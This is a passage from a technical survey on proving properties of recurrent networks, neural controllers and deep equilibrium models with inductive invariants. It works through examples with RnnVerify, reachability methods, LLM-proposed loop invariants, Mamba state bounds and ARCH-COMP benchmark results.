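- **Preservation:** if $m \le 3(t-1)$ and $x \le 3$, then $m + x \le 3t$, so the new value is at most $3t$. This is the limit that the invariant sets for time $t+1$.
- **Sufficiency:** by the fifth step the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

The limit of 15 is exact, since five inputs of 3 reach it. A sixth input of 3 would raise the output to 18, so the contract is false for a horizon of six steps, although the invariant still holds.

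If the preservation query is satisfiable, the proposed invariant fails and the tool needs another. If the contract query is satisfiable, the contract may be false, or the invariant may allow a state that no real run reaches. The query's result doesn't show which is the case, so the method is incomplete even when the underlying verifier is complete.

In the basic version, the condition on the inputs is the same at every step, and a violation at any step breaks the contract. Jacoby and colleagues extend this to conditions that change linearly with time, such as $4t \le x_t \le 5t$, and to contracts about one particular step.

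### Fixed limits and growing limits

Suppose the neuron keeps only half of its memory at each step:

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The statement $0 \le m \le 6$ is now an inductive invariant, because a state of at most 6 contributes at most 3 to the next state, the input adds at most 3, and the ReLU prevents negative values. Time does not appear in the invariant, so the output stays below 16 after any number of steps. The bound of 6 cannot be lowered, because repeated inputs of 3 give states of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, which approach 6.

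The original neuron has no fixed limit, because a limit $c$ would have to satisfy $c + 3 \le c$, which is impossible. No method could find one, since repeated inputs of 3 eventually push the state past any number. With the same inputs and a recurrent weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the smallest fixed limit is $3/(1-w)$, which is 30 for $w = 0.9$ and 300 for $w = 0.99$.

With learned weights, whether a bound on the state is an invariant can depend on which of the network's inputs receives the state. Bollig's second network, the one with untidy weights, approximates the maximum of two numbers with an error below 0.15 when both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we use it as the step of a running maximum. If the state goes into the network's first input, each new value of zero multiplies the state by 1.0783 and adds 0.07. After an initial value of 1, thirty zeros take the state above 17, and it grows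 without limit, although the true maximum is still 1. If the state goes into the second input instead, the multiplier is 0.9972, and "the state is between 0 and 25" is an inductive invariant, with 25 the smallest upper limit that works. A preservation query reveals this difference, but a contract on one step of the network would not.

### Searching for an invariant

The two queries check an invariant, but something has to propose it first. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant in every case, so tools usually fix its form, called a template, and search for the missing numbers. RnnVerify, the tool that Jacoby and colleagues built, limits each memory by two lines:

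$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

They chose lines because most network verifiers accept linear constraints. With one recurrent neuron, the tool can find the upper slope by binary search. If the preservation query fails, the slope is too small. If preservation succeeds but the contract query fails, the slope is too large. For the first neuron above, a search between −16 and 16 goes like this:

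| Slope tried | Do steps preserve it? | Largest output it allows | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – | raise |
| 8 | yes | 35 | lower |
| 4 | yes | 19 | lower |
| 2 | no | – | raise |
| 3 | yes | 15 | contract proved |

Any slope from 3 up to but not including 3.25 would have worked.

When neurons read each other's memories, changing one slope can invalidate another. Take two neurons, in an example adapted from the same paper:

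$$a_t = \text{ReLU}(a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad b_t = \text{ReLU}(-a_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The inputs again lie between −3 and 3. With a slope of 8 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, the limit on $a$ passes the check, because $8(t-1) + 3$ is at most $8t$. But $b$ can reach 3 in the first step, so its slope has to rise to 3. This allows $b$ to add more to $a$, which could then reach $16 + 6 + 3 = 25$ at the third step, above its limit of 24. A slope of 9 for $a$ is enough for three steps, and $T$ steps require a slope of $3T$.

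RnnVerify therefore solves for all the slopes of a layer together. It writes the preservation conditions as a mixed-integer linear program and uses the optimiser to find the tightest slopes that satisfy them. The program contains a copy of the conditions for each step up to $T$, so its size still grows with the number of steps. But each program covers only one layer, and solving these programs was never the bottleneck in the experiments.

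In the same year, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, found invariants without fixing a template. Their method starts with a polytope, a region with flat faces, that contains the current states. It computes where one step can take these states. If they all stay inside the polytope, it is an inductive invariant. Otherwise the method moves the faces outward to enclose the new states too, and repeats the check. If the polytope grows until it may include unsafe states, the method discards it, takes one exact step and restarts from there.

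This process may never finish. For the neuron that keeps half its memory, it produces upper limits of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, always short of 6. Program analysers avoid this with widening, which enlarges the region by more than the last step required. For example, rounding each limit up to a whole number gives 3, 5 and 6, where the search stops. But too much widening produces an invariant too weak to prove the contract. Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller enlargements because they expected the standard widening operator to be too coarse.

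One test of the method used a network with seven recurrent neurons, trained on a task from experimental psychology in which a subject judges whether a cloud of dots drifts left or right. A run takes 110 steps, with 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response. The allowed inputs differ between phases, so the method searches for a separate invariant for each of the last two. The main contract requires the network to choose the correct direction whenever every motion signal lies in a given range and all the signals point the same way.

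On 30 such ranges, with 100 minutes for each, the method settled 27 with invariants and 23 without. Intervals alone were enough for 19 of them. On eight harder ranges, where exact propagation produces too many polytopes, invariants raised the number settled from four to eight. Neither version settled the last three ranges, because the polytopes acquired around 100,000 faces within 15 steps. The verifier NNV, which uses star sets, settled each of these three in about half a second. NNV also did better on a second contract, about whether one strong signal in the wrong direction can trigger a wrong choice. It settled 29 of 48 cases, while the invariant method settled 23. Finding a polytope invariant requires exact geometry on the faces, which can take more computation than the steps it saves.

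### What RnnVerify proved in 2020

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to recognise which of 20 speakers produced a voice sample. Each network had about 220 neurons, mostly in ordinary layers after the recurrent part, which had one or two layers with two to eight memory units each. They took 25 random input vectors, repeated each one at every step, and allowed every number to change by up to 0.01. The contract was that the second-placed speaker could not overtake the first at the final step, so a proof does not cover the other 18 speakers.

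With horizons from 2 to 20 steps, this made 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%) and left the other 931 undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds, the mean 49 seconds and the longest 95 minutes. Marabou, the verifier that answered the queries, spent 85% of the total time on preservation. The number of proofs, out of 25, depended heavily on the network:

| Memories per recurrent layer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
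|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two networks account for almost half of the proofs. With eight memories in one layer, the method nearly stopped working after two steps, so the overall 67% would have been much lower on networks with larger states.

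The comparison with unrolling used a smaller network with a single hidden layer, because RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, could not handle the others. Both tools proved every contract in the main comparison, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. At 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not produced a result after 24 hours. These times come from 2020 verifiers. A faster verifier would speed up both approaches, but the unrolled network would still grow with the number of steps.

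The neuron that keeps half its memory shows why the proofs fail at longer horizons. RnnVerify's lines must pass through zero at $t = 1$, and the neuron can reach 3 in its first step, so the slope has to be at least 3. The tightest bound RnnVerify can prove is therefore $m \le 3(t-1)$, although the real state never exceeds 6. This bound allows outputs of up to 15 at the ninth step and 16.5 at the tenth. The contract "always below 16" holds at every step, but RnnVerify can prove it for only the first nine. Jacoby and colleagues explain their own results the same way, noting that the lines keep rising while the values in the networks typically don't. A template with a constant term would solve this case because it could express the limit of 6.

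A linear limit can also rise too slowly to pass the one-step check. Suppose a second neuron adds the first neuron's output to its own memory at each step. Its largest possible values are 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45, which grow with the square of the time. For a network of this kind, Jacoby and colleagues propose the limit $9(t-1)$ on the second memory over five steps. They justify it by adding up the steps, and the limit is true, but the one-step check would reject it. At the fourth step the limit allows a memory of 27 and the first neuron can contribute 12, so the sum of 39 exceeds the 36 allowed at the fifth. The smallest slope that passes is 12, which allows a final output of 63. The paper's contract requires an output below 60, so no line of this form can prove it, although the true maximum is 45. The curve $3t(t-1)/2$ would pass the check and give exactly 45, but it is not a linear constraint.

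*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, a later paper, reports the same weakness in invariant methods. They scale better than unrolling but often return "unknown" as their errors accumulate. The paper's method instead carries star sets from one step to the next. This avoids building the large unrolled network, but each proof again covers only one sequence length.

### Language models as a source of guesses

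Program verification now uses language models to propose invariants. The models don't need to be reliable, because a solver checks every candidate.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a C program that is close to the one-neuron example. A variable $a$ starts at 0, and a loop with a counter $j$ adds or subtracts 1 at each of $m$ repetitions. The contract is that $a$ ends between $-m$ and $m$. The invariant needs two parts:

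$$-(j-1) \le a \le j-1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \le j \le m+1$$

The first part has the same form as $3(t-1)$. A model prompted for an invariant found this part but left out the upper limit on $j$. Without that limit, the solver cannot conclude that the loop stops at $j = m+1$. The tool LORIS prompts the model to explain why its invariant should be sufficient, then has a model translate the explanation into logical implications. A solver found the faulty implication, that $j > m$ implies $j = m+1$. Given this error, the model added the missing limit. Using GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs, and 47 of a further 50 that involve non-linear arithmetic.

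*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) has the model work backwards from the postcondition, deriving the weakest condition that must hold before each piece of code. When an invariant fails, a Java verifier returns counterexamples. They report a success rate of 99.5% on 150 programs, 15 of which contained irrelevant code and sometimes misleading variable names.

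These rates don't show how much the models add to existing tools, which Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured in *Quokka* on 866 longer C programs from a verification competition. Quokka runs two checks in parallel, much like the two queries for a snapshot network. One checks whether the model's candidate is an invariant, and the other whether the contract follows if it is. The best of nine models, GPT-5.2, proposed valid invariants for 710 programs. With these, Quokka solved 21 programs within 60 seconds that the conventional verifier UAutomizer could not solve alone in that time. With a 500-second limit, the difference was one program. Quokka also solved 24 of a separate set of programs that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes.

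Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the solver timed out. Only seven of the proposed invariants were wrong. In 23 cases the model repeated the contract, exactly or nearly, and in nine it proposed something trivial, such as a simple bound. The models usually proposed true invariants, but these often did not make the proof easier.

All three tools take source code as input, and a weight matrix has no variable names from which a language model could guess an invariant. A language model could still propose an invariant for a snapshot network, and a verifier could check it with the same two queries.

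### Gated networks and state-space models

Jacoby and colleagues left gated networks such as LSTMs for future work. An LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, next to its hidden vector $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1, the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes all four from $h_{t-1}$ and the current input. The products formed with $\odot$ are not piecewise linear, so the encodings for ReLU networks don't apply. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) identifies these products as the main difficulty for verifiers that use over-approximation.

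However, we can find a rough invariant without a solver. Every entry of $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1 whatever the weights, so if the inputs are bounded, the forget gate $f_t$ never exceeds some number $\varphi$ below 1. Each entry of the cell state then stays between $-1/(1-\varphi)$ and $1/(1-\varphi)$, by the same argument as for the neuron that keeps half its memory. This limit is 100 when $\varphi$ is 0.99 and grows without bound as $\varphi$ approaches 1.

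State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks that compete with transformers. In 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* described their formal verification as largely unexplored. For Mamba, one of the best-known of these models, Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, give an invariant that avoids the problem with the forget gate. Each number in Mamba's state follows the rule

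$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,c_t, \qquad 0 < a_t < 1$$

where the model computes both $a_t$ and $c_t$ from its input. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and $c_t$. If both lie between $-M$ and $M$, their average does too, so this range is an inductive invariant for every sequence length. It does not matter how close $a_t$ comes to 1, because the weight on the new value shrinks by the same amount. The neuron that keeps half its memory fits this pattern as well. Before the ReLU, it averages its old state with $2x_t$, which lies between −6 and 6.

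Humphries and Midgley checked this proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. $M$ must also be valid for every input the model might receive. They obtain $M$ from the normalisation at the start of each block of layers, which keeps its output within limits set by its parameters, and carry those limits forward with interval arithmetic. The code that does this uses ordinary floating-point numbers and has no formal proof.

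A limit on the state doesn't show that the model is robust, which requires comparing two runs. In Mamba, $a_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed positive rate and $\Delta_t$ is a step size that the model computes from the input. Suppose a change to the input changes $\Delta_t$ by at most a factor $e^\rho$ and $c_t$ by at most $\eta$. If both runs start from the same state within the range, their states never differ by more than

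$$\eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1)$$

at any step. With $M = 1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0$, this is about 0.02. The proof shows that the difference in $a_t$ between the runs is at most $(e^\rho - 1)(1 - a_t)$, so the gap between the two states obeys the same averaging rule as the state itself. The closest earlier bound, by Cao and colleagues, grows in proportion to the sequence length unless the step size has a positive lower limit. For small changes, Humphries and Midgley's bound is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. It applies to a version of Mamba with an exact update rule. The released code uses a slightly different one, for which the step size must have an upper limit, and the theorem does not cover the complex-valued state of Mamba-3.

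The guarantee is much weaker for a whole block of a trained model. Researchers trained two small models on one day of stock-market order data and computed bounds on how far a block's output could move after a small change to its normalised input. The bounds hold at every length, but they are between 300,000 and 3.2 million times larger than the changes that gradient attacks found.

This looseness comes from assuming the worst case separately at each stage, even when no single input could produce all of them together, and not from the number of steps. In one block, Humphries and Midgley compared the bound at each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. The ratio was 8 at the input to the recurrence, 537 at $c_t$, about 15,000 at the state, 324,000 after the layer that reads the state and 46.5 million at the output. These ratios overstate the looseness because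 random perturbations rarely produce the worst case. Humphries and Midgley also computed a bound around one known input sequence. For small perturbations, it was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found, but it covers only changes to that sequence.

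## How is a network proved safe when its outputs change its next inputs?

In the earlier examples, the contract fixed the range of every input in advance. That doesn't work for a network that steers a vehicle, because each output moves the vehicle and the vehicle's new position becomes the network's next input. A few bad outputs in a row could take the vehicle to a position outside the precondition, where a proof about the network alone would no longer apply.

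The proof has to treat the network (the controller) and whatever it acts on (the environment) as a single transition system. Such a system has a set of states, some of them initial, and a rule for which states can follow which. One step is

$$u_t = f(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the environment's state, $f$ is the controller and $g$ is the environment's response. If the controller is a recurrent network, the state also includes its hidden vector. If the environment is partly unpredictable, for example because of wind, $g$ gives a set of possible next states and the proof has to cover all of them.

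### A loop small enough to check by hand

Suppose $x$ is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right, and

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

Without steering, the distance grows by 10% per step. A network has learned to output roughly $-0.5x$, and a verifier has proved that its output is within 0.02 of $-0.5x$ whenever $|x| \le 1$. Neither fact makes the vehicle safe by itself. The environment's equation lets $x$ grow without limit, and the network's contract doesn't imply that $|x|$ stays below 1. But together they give

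$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.6\,|x_t| + 0.02$$

If $|x| \le 1$ before a step, then $|x| \le 0.62$ after it, so $|x| \le 1$ is an inductive invariant. At each step, the invariant implies the network's precondition, and the network's contract then ensures that the invariant still holds after the step.

The same inequality shows that the vehicle gets close to the centre. Starting from 1, the limits on $|x|$ after each step are 0.62, 0.392, 0.255, 0.173, 0.124 and 0.094, so $|x|$ falls below 0.1 within six steps. It then stays below 0.1, because $0.6 \cdot 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.08$. We can't prove that it reaches zero, because at a distance of 0.05 the network's error may cancel the whole correction.

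"The vehicle never leaves the lane" is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. "It eventually comes within 0.1 of the centre" is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. Proofs of liveness use a termination measure, here $|x|$. As long as $|x| \ge 0.1$, each step lowers it by at least $0.4 \cdot 0.1 - 0.02 = 0.02$. The proof needs this minimum because a real number can keep shrinking without ever reaching a given value, as the sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on never reaches 0.5. The minimum alone limits the number of steps to about 45, and the full inequality lowers that limit to six.

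### Barrier certificates, Lyapunov functions and k-induction

Control engineers have a similar tool called a barrier certificate. This is a function $B$ of the state that is at most zero on every initial state and positive on every unsafe state, and that can't go from at most zero to positive in one step. The states with $B \le 0$ therefore form an inductive invariant. If $|x| > 1$ is unsafe, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works for the vehicle. In continuous time there is no next step, so a common version of the last condition requires $B$ to be decreasing wherever it equals zero.

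A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step that starts outside the target. It resembles a termination measure without the minimum decrease, so it normally proves that the state approaches the target, not that it reaches it. It also proves safety, because a step can't leave the set of states where $V$ is below a given value. If the network's output were exactly $-0.5x$, then $|x|$ would be a Lyapunov function for the vehicle. With the error of 0.02, $|x|$ is sure to fall only while it exceeds 0.05, so the vehicle approaches the range from $-0.05$ to $0.05$ instead of the centre.

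With k-induction, one assumes the contract for $k$ consecutive states instead of one. The proof must show that the first $k$ states of every run satisfy the contract, and that any $k$ consecutive states that satisfy it lead to another that does. Suppose the controller remembers the previous position and outputs $-0.8x_t + 0.2x_{t-1}$, so that

$$x_{t+1} = 0.3\,x_t + 0.2\,x_{t-1}$$

Now $|x| \le 1$ is not preserved, because it does not limit the remembered position. If $x_t = 1$ and the remembered position is 10, the next position is 2.3. Induction with $k = 2$ assumes that both positions are at most 1 in size, so the next is at most 0.5 in size. The ordinary invariant "both the current and the remembered position are at most 1 in size" would also work. With k-induction, nobody has to think of that invariant, but the query contains $k$ copies of the network, as in unrolling.

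### Splitting the preservation proof

The vehicle proof was short because the network's contract related its output to its input. Bound propagation often gives only a range of outputs, which for $|x| \le 1$ is −0.52 to 0.52. If a solver combines this range with any position in the lane, the next position could be as large as $1.1 + 0.52 = 1.62$, so preservation seems to fail.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, solve this with an intermediate statement, which they call a bridge, about the controller's inputs and outputs. Given a candidate invariant $I$, they replace the preservation condition with two smaller ones:

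$$I(x) \wedge u = f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Bridge}(x,u)$$
$$\text{Bridge}(x,u) \wedge x' = g(x,u) \;\Rightarrow\; I(x')$$

The first condition involves only the network and the second only the environment, so each can go to a suitable tool. Their algorithm computes a range of outputs for the whole invariant with the bound-propagation engine of α,β-CROWN. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the environment can leave the invariant. If it can, the algorithm cuts the region in half along each dimension and repeats the check on the pieces. For the vehicle, using the ranges that the network's contract allows, this gives:

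| Position | Output | Next position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.52 to 0.52 | −1.62 to 1.62 | split |
| 0 to 1 | −0.52 to 0.02 | −0.52 to 1.12 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.27 to 0.02 | −0.27 to 0.57 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.52 to −0.23 | 0.03 to 0.87 | proved |

The negative side is the mirror image. The finished bridge lists four position ranges, each with its output range. A bridge that constrained only the outputs could not have worked, because it would allow the steering for a position of −1 to occur at +1. The algorithm also stops if it finds a piece from which every step leaves the invariant, since this refutes the candidate. Otherwise it might keep splitting forever, although this never happened in the experiments.

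Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on controllers that guide an object through a rectangular region by choosing its horizontal and vertical speed. In a second version, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. The networks had two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons. The alternative was to give Z3 the entire preservation condition as one query, with a limit of one hour. These are some of the times in seconds:

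| Neurons per layer | One query | Split | One query, uncertain speed | Split, uncertain speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 3,002 | 0.42 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | over 3,600 | 0.46 |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.21 | over 3,600 | 1.43 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | over 3,600 | 5.23 |

The method proved preservation in 17 of the 18 cases and refuted it in the other, the 128-neuron network with known speed. That network may still be safe. All the controllers had the same candidate invariant, a rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region, and this network might leave the rectangle without leaving the safe region.

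The proofs hold for any number of steps, but they cover only safety, not whether the object reaches its goal. Zhou and Tripakis also chose the rectangle themselves, and finding a candidate is often the harder problem. The object has only two coordinates, so splitting every dimension in half makes four pieces, but the same split would make 4,096 for a typical drone model with twelve state variables.

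### Controllers with memory

A controller often can't observe everything it needs. For example, its measurements may include a pole's angle but not how fast the pole is falling. A recurrent network can estimate the speed from successive observations, but the invariant then has to cover the network's hidden vector as well as the environment.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) considers three kinds of contract: a condition holds after $k$ steps, one condition holds until another becomes true within $k$ steps, or a condition always holds. For the third, Hosseini and Lomuscio compute every action the agent might take while the condition holds, and check that none of these actions can break it. This check is sound for any number of steps, but it combines every action with every position, so it would fail on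 the vehicle for the same reason as the first row of the splitting table. The paper is a short abstract without experiments.

Two years later, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended the method to several agents and to all of linear temporal logic (LTL). This is a language for contracts about whole runs, built from operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", which can be nested. No algorithm can settle every such contract, so they combine three partial methods:

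- **Bounded paths.** If every run meets a condition within $k$ steps, "eventually" is proved. If some run breaks a condition within $k$ steps, "always" is refuted.
- **Lassos.** If a run returns to an earlier state without having met a condition, it can repeat that cycle forever, which refutes "eventually".
- **Inductive invariants.** To prove "always", the algorithm collects the states reachable from the start until a step adds no new ones. At the same time it starts from all conceivable states and follows them forward until every state that remains satisfies the condition.

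The lasso algorithm has a flaw as printed. It only checks whether the sets of possible states at two different times overlap, but two different runs can cause that overlap. For example, one contract requires the vehicle to eventually come within 0.1 of the centre. The positions that violate this condition range from 0.1 to 1 at the start and from 0.1 to 0.62 after one step. Because these ranges overlap, the test would report a violation, even though we have proved that the vehicle gets there within six steps. A correct test has to find a single run that returns to one of its own earlier states.

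The experiments use four standard environments for training agents. Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in the environments' equations with piecewise-linear approximations, so a proof about the approximated equations doesn't necessarily hold for the original ones.

In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the contract is that the cart always stays near the centre and the pole within a given angle. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons met this contract for all four angles tested, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. A policy with one layer of 16 failed for all four. For a policy with one layer of 32, the tool found an invariant for the strictest angle in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two wider angles. The policy also meets those two contracts, because they follow from the strictest one, so the timeouts were due to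 the search.

In the Pendulum environment, the contract requires the pole to eventually swing upright. Bound propagation settled none of the cases, so the tool had to use exact MILP encodings. For the policy with two recurrent layers, the tool timed out on three of four thresholds. In Simple Spread, two or four agents try to cover a set of landmarks. The contracts for this environment had bounded horizons of up to nine steps, and running times grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

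The paper reports that its method is up to ten times faster than earlier ones. The comparison used Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft in wind, and a contract about the lander's angle after $t$ steps. For the first two steps, bound propagation took at most 0.1 seconds, while the 2023 method took 6 to 20 seconds. From the fourth step on, the new method was only 1.3 to 4.1 times as fast. At ten steps it took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the 2023 method. RNSVerify, an older unrolling tool, timed out at six steps.

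### Estimating how often a policy fails

Networks with memory are hard to verify partly because most hidden vectors never occur. A verifier that bounds each entry of the hidden vector separately also includes combinations that no real history produces, and it may find violations there. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) instead estimates how often the hidden vectors that can occur lead a policy to choose a bad action.

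They record the pairs of environment states and hidden vectors that arise during training, and use them to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden vector can occur in a given state. They then draw random hidden vectors, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to a bad action. If $N$ is the number kept, the measured rate is within $\epsilon$ of the true rate among accepted vectors with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

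$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of 2 percentage points and $\delta = 0.0005$, this is about 10,400 samples. The classifier's own errors widen the final margin.

Their main test has an agent cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The policies are small gated recurrent networks with 4 to 12 hidden neurons. The baseline calculates the rate from linear bounds, with the same classifier:

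| Grid | Baseline | Baseline time | Estimate (99% confidence) | Estimate without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.43% | 216 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | none | over 45 min | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.94% |

Each estimate took about 0.02 seconds, not counting the classifier's training. The last column shows how much impossible hidden vectors distort the result.

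These estimates are useful for comparing policies, but they don't cover every case, which is the central feature of a contract. The true rate on the largest grid could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. Even if no sample had failed, the formula would not rule out rare failures, and halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare violations and depends on how much of the possible behaviour occurred in training. The margin also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random vectors as on the validation data used to measure its error.

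A probabilistic guarantee also doesn't support induction in the same way. If each step preserves an invariant with probability 99%, the chance that the invariant still holds after 100 steps may be only 37%.

### What tools solved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verifiers for physical systems, with a category for neural controllers. The environments follow differential equations, and in most benchmarks the controller updates its output at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds. Most tools compute an over-approximation of all the states the system can reach during a given period. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks:

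| Benchmark | Time covered | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 5 or 20 s | all three controllers proved |
| Unicycle | 10 s | proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 steps | refuted |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 0.4 or 1 s | one controller proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 2 s | refuted |
| Attitude control | 3 s | proved |
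| Quadrotor | 5 s | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unsettled |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 6 s | both controllers proved |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | proved for fewer starting states |

At least one tool settled ten of the twelve. The aircraft contract is false because some initial climb rates lead to a near-collision. For the other climb rates, the tools examined only fixed rules for how the pilot responds, although the contract covers every permitted response.

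Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, although simulations look safe. Sasaki and colleagues blame its non-linear contract, in which the speed limit rises with the distance to the other craft, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares. In cart-pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and each action adds some over-approximation. CORA proved the cart-pole contract only after the range of starting values was shrunk to 40% of its original size in every dimension.

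Training can make a controller easier to verify. In the navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on individual states, after splitting the starting region many times, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states. A proof also depends on the model of the environment. For the single pendulum, three tools proved that the network satisfies its contract when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. immrax models the controller as updating continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the contract.

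None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the set of settled cases is essentially the same as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. All the time horizons are bounded, so the comparison does not test invariants that hold indefinitely.

### Networks as certificates

The vehicle's termination measure, $|x|$, equals $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which is a network with two neurons. More generally, a trained network can serve as the invariant or termination measure of another system, and researchers call such a network a neural certificate. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses this idea to verify digital circuits. The circuits are ordinary designs written by engineers, and only the certificate is a network.

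Their network assigns an integer $V$ to each state of the circuit, combined with a small automaton that watches for violations of the contract. Some of the combined states are marked, and a run that violates the contract would have to visit marked states infinitely often. The method searches for network weights and a threshold $\kappa$ that meet these conditions:

- Every initial state has $V \le \kappa$.
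- From a state with $V \le \kappa$, no step increases $V$.
- If that state is marked, the step lowers $V$ by at least 1.

The states with $V \le \kappa$ then form an inductive invariant, and $V$ is a termination measure for the violation. Because a circuit has finitely many states, $V$ can fall only finitely many times, so no run can violate the contract.

One solver chooses weights that satisfy the conditions on sample states and steps. A second solver searches all the circuit's states for a counterexample. The method adds any counterexample to the samples and tries again. If no weights fit the samples, it tries a larger network. As with invariants that language models propose, only the second solver's check has to be reliable.

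Giacobbe and colleagues compared their method with leading hardware verifiers on 634 tasks. For contracts that combine safety and liveness, it was faster than the best competitor on 61% of the tasks, and at least 100 times faster on 43%. For liveness alone, it was faster on 66%. It had no advantage for safety alone, where every approach finished 80% of the tasks in under a second.

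## What can be proved about a network that iterates until it settles?

The recurrent networks and controllers in the previous sections receive something new at every step. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) receives a single input $x$ and applies the same layer to its state again and again until the state stops changing. The final state $z^*$ determines the output:

$$z^* = f(x, z^*), \qquad y = Vz^* + v$$

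A fixed point is a state that a further step leaves unchanged. In 2019, Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced a network design that iterates until it reaches a fixed point, partly because training such a network takes no more memory when it iterates longer.

The neuron that keeps half its memory becomes a DEQ if its input stays the same:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(0.5z + x)$$

If $x = 1$ and the state starts at 0, it goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2. For any positive $x$, it settles at $2x$.

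### When is there exactly one settled state?

Other weights can leave a network with no fixed point, or with several:

| Layer | Fixed points | Repeating the layer from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(0.5z + 1)$ | 2 | approaches 2 |
| $\text{ReLU}(z + 1)$ | none | grows forever |
| $\text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$ | 0 and 1 | stays at 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(-2z + 3)$ | 1 | alternates between 0 and 3 |

The best-known guarantee is Banach's theorem. If a step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some $q < 1$, there is exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any starting state. The first layer satisfies this condition with $q = 0.5$, while the last layer has exactly one fixed point without satisfying it.

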